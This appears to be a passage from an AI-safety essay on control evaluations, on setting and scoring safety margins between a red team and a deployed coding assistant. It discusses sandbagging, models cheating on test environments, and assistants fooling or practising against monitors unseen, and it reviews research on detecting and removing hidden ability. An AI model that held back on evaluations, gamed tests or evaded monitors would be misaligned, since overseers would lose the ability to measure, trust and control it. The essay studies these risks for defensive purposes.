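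Problems that outsiders find can show how complete the red team's search was. Suppose the red team found 20 flaws before release and outsiders later searched the same version independently and found 10, of which the red team already knew 8. The red team had therefore found about 80% of what an independent search turns up. If that share applies to all flaws, there are about

20 / 0.8 = 25

in total, so the red team missed about five, and three of those are still unknown. The estimate is probably too low, because both groups tend to find the easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. It also shows why finding more than outsiders isn't enough. This red team found twice as many flaws as they did and still left some undiscovered.

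Incident reports are the least useful evidence for setting the size of the margin, though they may be the most important for other reasons. They are rare and arrive late, and nobody knows how many attempts were made for each incident reported. They are better at exposing a false assumption than at measuring how far a margin fell short. For example, METR's investigation of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident found that agents meant to be isolated from one another had shared information. After such a finding, a company should check whether its own evaluation makes the same assumption before it adds another doubling to the margin. Google's framework commits it to trying to learn from incidents and from monitoring after release, but a company can do that systematically only if it has written down what it expected.

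### Scoring a margin afterwards

Before each deployment window, the company could record its measurement of the assistant, the gain it predicts, and the margin it has set aside to cover that gain. When the window closes, a frozen-model re-test gives the observed gain. The same team should also estimate how much ability the first evaluation missed, since a margin can fail because of a poor measurement even if the forecast of later gains was good. Here is an invented record for four windows of three months each, in doublings, which leaves the present gap aside:

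| Window | Predicted gain | Margin set aside | Observed gain | Exceeded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | No |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | No |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 | No |

The observed gains exceeded predictions by an average of 0.175 of a doubling, mostly because of the third window. The company was right to raise its forecast and its margin afterward.

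Counting only how often gains exceeded the margin would favour a company that always set aside an enormous one. To discourage both mistakes, an auditor could use a standard penalty for forecasts of this kind. If the margin is meant to fail only 5% of the time, the penalty is

0.95 × (observed gain − margin), when the gain exceeds the margin

0.05 × (margin − observed gain), when it doesn't

A shortfall therefore carries 19 times the penalty of an equal amount of unused margin. The four windows above give penalties of 0.03, 0.015, 0.285 and 0.045, for a total of 0.375. A company that set aside four doublings every time would never have fallen short, but its total penalty would be 0.65. The company should base the target, 5% here, on its tolerance for risk. If losing the red team's lead could cause a catastrophe, the company might choose 1%, and a shortfall would then carry 99 times the penalty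 of an equal amount of unused margin.

One company would learn slowly from its own record. Twelve windows would take three years, and even if no margin failed in that time, the result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22%. Three failures in 12 windows would be good evidence that the margins were too small, because the chance of three or more is only about 2% if a margin fails 5% of the time. Developers could learn faster by pooling their records and re-testing several old models at once, though models of the same age wouldn't be fully independent.

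An outside team should measure the observed gain. The team that set the margin could make its forecast look good by putting little effort into the re-test, even without meaning to. An outside team with access to the saved weights, the original tasks and the original forecast would have less reason to stop early. It could also publish results in doublings without revealing how the safeguards work.

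## Gains that a fixed margin cannot cover

A record of past windows helps a company set its next margin only if later gains resemble earlier ones. A fixed margin, such as 1.75 doublings, also works only if gains have an upper limit, the company can roughly forecast that limit, and its tests still measure ability correctly at that level. Each of these conditions can fail, sometimes without warning in the company's records.

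### A small gain and a large jump

Suppose an attack on the safeguards takes 20 steps, all of them necessary, and the coding assistant succeeds at each step 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds with probability

0.9^20 ≈ 12%

If a better scaffold raises the success rate per step to 97%, the probability becomes

0.97^20 ≈ 54%

An increase of seven percentage points per step has made the attack more than four times as likely to succeed. A company that tracked only completed attacks would see a sudden jump and might think nobody could have forecast it.

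The best reply is to measure the steps. The failure rate per step fell from 10% to 3%, and the company could have watched that happen gradually. It can also express the change as a time horizon. If every step takes a skilled person equally long, the number of steps the assistant can complete half the time is

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

where p is the success rate per step. This gives 6.6 steps at 90% and 22.8 at 97%, a gain of about 1.8 doublings. On this scale the jump looks like an ordinary gain, though it is still slightly more than the company's whole margin.

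Measuring the success rate of individual steps takes a lot of data, because small errors compound over the whole attack. If the assistant succeeds in 90 of 100 tries at a typical step, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 82.6% to 94.5%, and the 20-step attack could succeed from 2% to 32% of the time. An average can also hide one step that the assistant can't do. If the assistant succeeds 97% of the time at 19 steps and never at the last one, its average is 92% but the attack always fails. A new tool that makes the last step as easy as the others would raise the attack's success rate from 0% to 54%. The company could anticipate this by testing each step separately.

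Single-attempt tests of the 20 steps the red team thought of would miss two kinds of gain. The assistant may find a shorter route, and a five-step attack succeeds 59% of the time even if its success rate per step stays at 90%. Or a scaffold might let the assistant notice a failed step and retry it once, which would raise the rate per step to 99% and the chance of completing all 20 to 82%.

The company should therefore also test whole attacks and compare their success rate with the rate predicted from the individual steps. If whole attacks succeed more often than predicted, the steps may not be independent, or the red team's model may have found a route that the company hadn't listed. But this comparison only reveals routes that somebody has already used in a test.

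### Ability held in reserve

If a model sandbags, the company's measurement understates its ability, and a later prompt or round of fine-tuning could bring out the rest. Suppose the assistant's real time horizon is 16 hours, but it holds back and evaluators measure two hours. The gap is three doublings, so a margin of 1.75 doublings was too small from the start. More testing may not help, because a model that recognises the test can keep holding back.

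If the red team attacks with the same model, the attack model may hold back too. Giving it ten times the tokens would then add little to the attack, and the company could mistake a weak attack for strong safeguards.

Sandbagging is hard to detect because evaluators have to compare a model's score with its true ability, which, as *Propensities Please* (2026) notes, they may not know. Redwood Research suggests three kinds of evidence that a model isn't sandbagging: it can't work out how to, its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and it does well on easy problems and worse on hard ones, as expected. Sandbagging on only a few tasks may also make the scores on those tasks look odd, and ordinary training is likely to remove sandbagging that covers many tasks.

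This is fairly reassuring about programming, where a developer knows what to expect from a new model, but much less so about deceiving a monitor, where there is no long record of scores to compare with.

Redwood judged in its essay that the models of the time were not capable of such targeted sandbagging. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) have since found in *Exploration Hacking* that frontier models can reason explicitly about holding back during training if they know enough about how the training works. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and observed substantial reasoning by the model about the evaluation environment. Neither result shows that a model has secretly sandbagged in a real evaluation, but developers can no longer assume that models are incapable of it.

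### When fine-tuning removes underperformance

If a developer can't show that sandbagging is unlikely, it can train the model on the dangerous task until any underperformance disappears. Redwood breaks the case for this into claims that a developer would have to defend, and each can fail:

1. The training tasks bring out the underperformance. This can fail when the developer has few tasks. With ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing, the model might hold back on only one, and that one might be in the test set. Developers may also make the two sets different on purpose, so that training doesn't teach the skill they want to measure. And a model may recognise that a person wrote the demonstrations, imitate them in training and still hold back when it writes its own answers.
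2. The training signal punishes underperformance. People have to recognise a poor effort, or demonstrate something as good as the model's best. They may be unable to if the model is better than they are, or if its best strategies don't resemble theirs.
3. Training removes what it punishes. This is plausible because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule that a model could learn from few examples. But a handful of demonstrations may still be too few, and a model that holds back very rarely may hardly be affected. Some abilities might not come from training at all, such as learning over a month from its own notes, so training might not bring them out.

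Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores of its own attempts, also cannot reward the model's best strategies if the model never tries them. Redwood thinks people could often deal with this by suggesting a strategy and checking that the model carries it out, but they would need to know of a good strategy.

Demonstrations are especially hard to get in control evaluations. If the safeguards have stopped every attack, the company has no successful attacks to train on. It could collect some against a weakened monitor, but the training tasks would then differ from the real test, which weakens the first claim.

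### Experiments with hidden ability

Researchers test these claims on models they have trained to underperform, so that they know how much ability there is to recover. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

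On tasks with long answers, such as programming, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the model's full performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one group of problems also restored performance on others, and reinforcement learning often worked when the researchers could only grade answers. But when the demonstrations were often wrong, or the model couldn't imitate them well, adding more of them didn't restore full performance.

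Detection has proved harder. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) describes a test that makes small random changes to a model's weights, which can disrupt sandbagging and raise the model's score. Depending on the model, 61% to 100% of single trials raised a sandbagging model's score by more than the largest increase seen when the same model wasn't sandbagging.

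In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried the method on models that a red team had built to avoid detection. Scores rose by an average of 9% on tasks where the models sandbagged and 4% where they didn't, but the difference was inconsistent. Their main experiment was a game between two teams made up mostly of AISI staff. The red team trained five models, two of which sandbagged. The other three were harmless but had odd behaviors meant to arouse suspicion. The blue team had to identify which models sandbagged.

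With 160 person-hours and no permission to train the models, the blue team classified one of the five correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and flagged all three harmless ones as sandbagging. One of those three was a copy of the trusted model the team was using for comparison, with extra layers that did nothing. After another 80 person-hours with training allowed, the team classified two correctly.

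Removing the underperformance was easier than detecting it. A single correct demonstration of a task restored full performance on that task in both sandbagging models. Models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too, one of them by 10 percentage points on a science test, so an improvement didn't show that a model had been sandbagging. A company setting a margin can still fine-tune the assistant, measure it again and use the higher score, because it doesn't need to know why the score rose.

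The higher score may even be too high. One model sandbagged only on security exercises. Its real reserve there was 13 points, but a demonstration raised its score by about 35. Training it on other tasks did not raise its score on those exercises, so a company that trains on the wrong task could miss the reserve entirely. Taylor and colleagues also warn that real sandbagging may be harder to remove than the sandbagging they trained into their models. Both of their sandbagging models came from the same base model.

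Results from 2026 support fine-tuning on demonstrations over reinforcement learning. Jang and colleagues trained a model to hold back on a programming benchmark. It could pass about 65% of the tests but passed only about 20% when it held back. In the version trained most strongly to hold back, fine-tuning on correct examples recovered the ability within about 100 training steps, which reinforcement learning failed to do. A smaller model had written the examples, so the result partly answers the worry about demonstrations from weaker teachers, at least where a program can pick out the correct answers.

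*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that small models told to underperform on a multiple-choice test favoured certain answer positions, rather than avoiding answers they knew were right, as a person who scores well below chance is probably doing. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues found in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) that a detector that catches one sandbagging model can miss another that has been adapted to evade it.

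### Ideas the red team never has

Even with a model that tries its best, the red team can test only the attacks that its people or the model come up with. Redwood thinks a model may be better than people in some narrow ways even if it isn't better in general. Reinforcement learning could search for strategies that people wouldn't guess, but there may be too many possibilities to search thoroughly.

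More resources can compensate if the missing idea is rare but within reach. Suppose an hour of thought has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a certain attack. A red team that spends 2,000 hours has an 18% chance of finding it. If it runs 30 copies of its attack model day and night for a month, or 21,600 hours, the chance is

1 − e^(−21,600 / 10,000) ≈ 88%

More hours, like extra samples, won't help if the attack model has no chance of producing the idea, or if nobody recognises it as a good one.

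The best reply is that the assistant usually has less time, less information and fewer tries than the red team. To use an idea that the red team missed in a month of full-time effort, the assistant would have to think of it in spare moments and make it work on the first try.

This reply becomes weaker as the deployment grows. If the company runs 1,000 copies of the assistant continuously for three months, they work a total of 2.16 million hours. Just 1% of that time spent on private planning would be 21,600 hours, as many as the red team's 30 copies get. One copy with a good idea may be enough, and copies that can share notes can build on one another's ideas.

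The assistant may also no longer lack attempts or information, for example if it can run a copy of the monitor and practise against it unnoticed. The company can at least check these conditions directly, because it knows how many copies of the assistant it runs and can control what they share and which systems they can access. It can only estimate how inventive they are.

### When the scale stops working

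A margin measured in doublings needs a reliable estimate to start from. METR couldn't get one for GPT-5.6 Sol from its software tasks, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. The model's estimated time horizon at a 50% success rate depended mostly on how METR scored those attempts. The last column of the table applies the running example's margin of 1.75 doublings, which multiplies the time horizon by about 3.4.

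| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Time horizon the red team would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 38 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 239 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | none given | more than 900 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. The lowest and highest are at least 4.6 doublings apart, which is more than two and a half times the margin. Even the interval for the standard method spans three doublings. If a company started from the 11.3-hour estimate and built a red team that performed at 38 hours, it would have no lead if the true figure were 71 hours.

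It would also struggle to show that its red team performed at the 38-hour level, since the test would need many tasks that each take a skilled person about a week. At the 900-hour level, each task would take more than five months. Multiplying an unreliable number by 3.4 doesn't produce a usable margin, because nobody can tell whether the red team has reached it.

METR based its judgement of the risk on other evidence. Benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, so METR concluded that it wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. Rough evidence can support such a conclusion when the model is still far from dangerous, but it can't show that a red team is 1.75 doublings ahead.

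How to score cheating also depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. If the company wants to know how much honest work a model can do, it makes sense to count cheating as failure. A control evaluation tests whether a model can get around restrictions, and finding flaws in the test environment is a closely related skill. Counting cheating as success is probably safer there, although real safeguards may not have the same flaws.

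A company could compare the red team and the assistant directly instead of placing them on a time-horizon scale. If both attack the same weakened monitor, and the red team succeeds on 80% of tasks and the assistant on 40%, the red team is ahead on those tasks. But the company has to trust that the assistant tried, and the comparison doesn't show how much the assistant could later improve before it caught up.

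### Other ways to limit the risk

Shortening the deployment window limits later gains in the assistant's ability, but not ability that it is already hiding. It also doesn't help a company whose tasks can't measure the assistant's ability, because the same tasks probably still won't work a month later.

A stopping rule says in advance what would make the company withdraw the assistant. The obvious trigger is the first attack it catches. By the earlier formula, if the company catches half of failed attacks, an assistant that succeeds on 2% of its tries has a 4% chance of success before the company catches it. If hidden ability raises its success rate to 60%, that chance is

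0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 75%

So this rule helps least when the margin falls furthest short. A better rule would apply before any attack. The company could agree to stop relying on a margin once the uncertainty in the assistant's measured ability is wider than the margin, as it would have been for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Safety arguments based on alignment don't require the red team to outmatch the system, but they too can fail if a model hides its bad tendencies. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI's monitoring caught and reported incidents, because worse tendencies would probably show too. METR would be more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It says a traditional pre-release evaluation can't rule this out, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

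Narrowing the deployment depends least on knowing what the assistant can do. If the assistant has no route to the live software, it can't put a faulty change there, even if it finds a better way to fool the monitor. The company could let the assistant write only test code or internal tools. It could also keep backups that the assistant can't reach so that engineers can undo damage, though backups don't help if the assistant leaks data. The company still has to show that these limits hold, because a capable assistant may find a way around them, but engineers can check a short list of permissions more thoroughly than they can predict attacks. Narrowing the deployment also means that the assistant does less of the work the company wanted it for.
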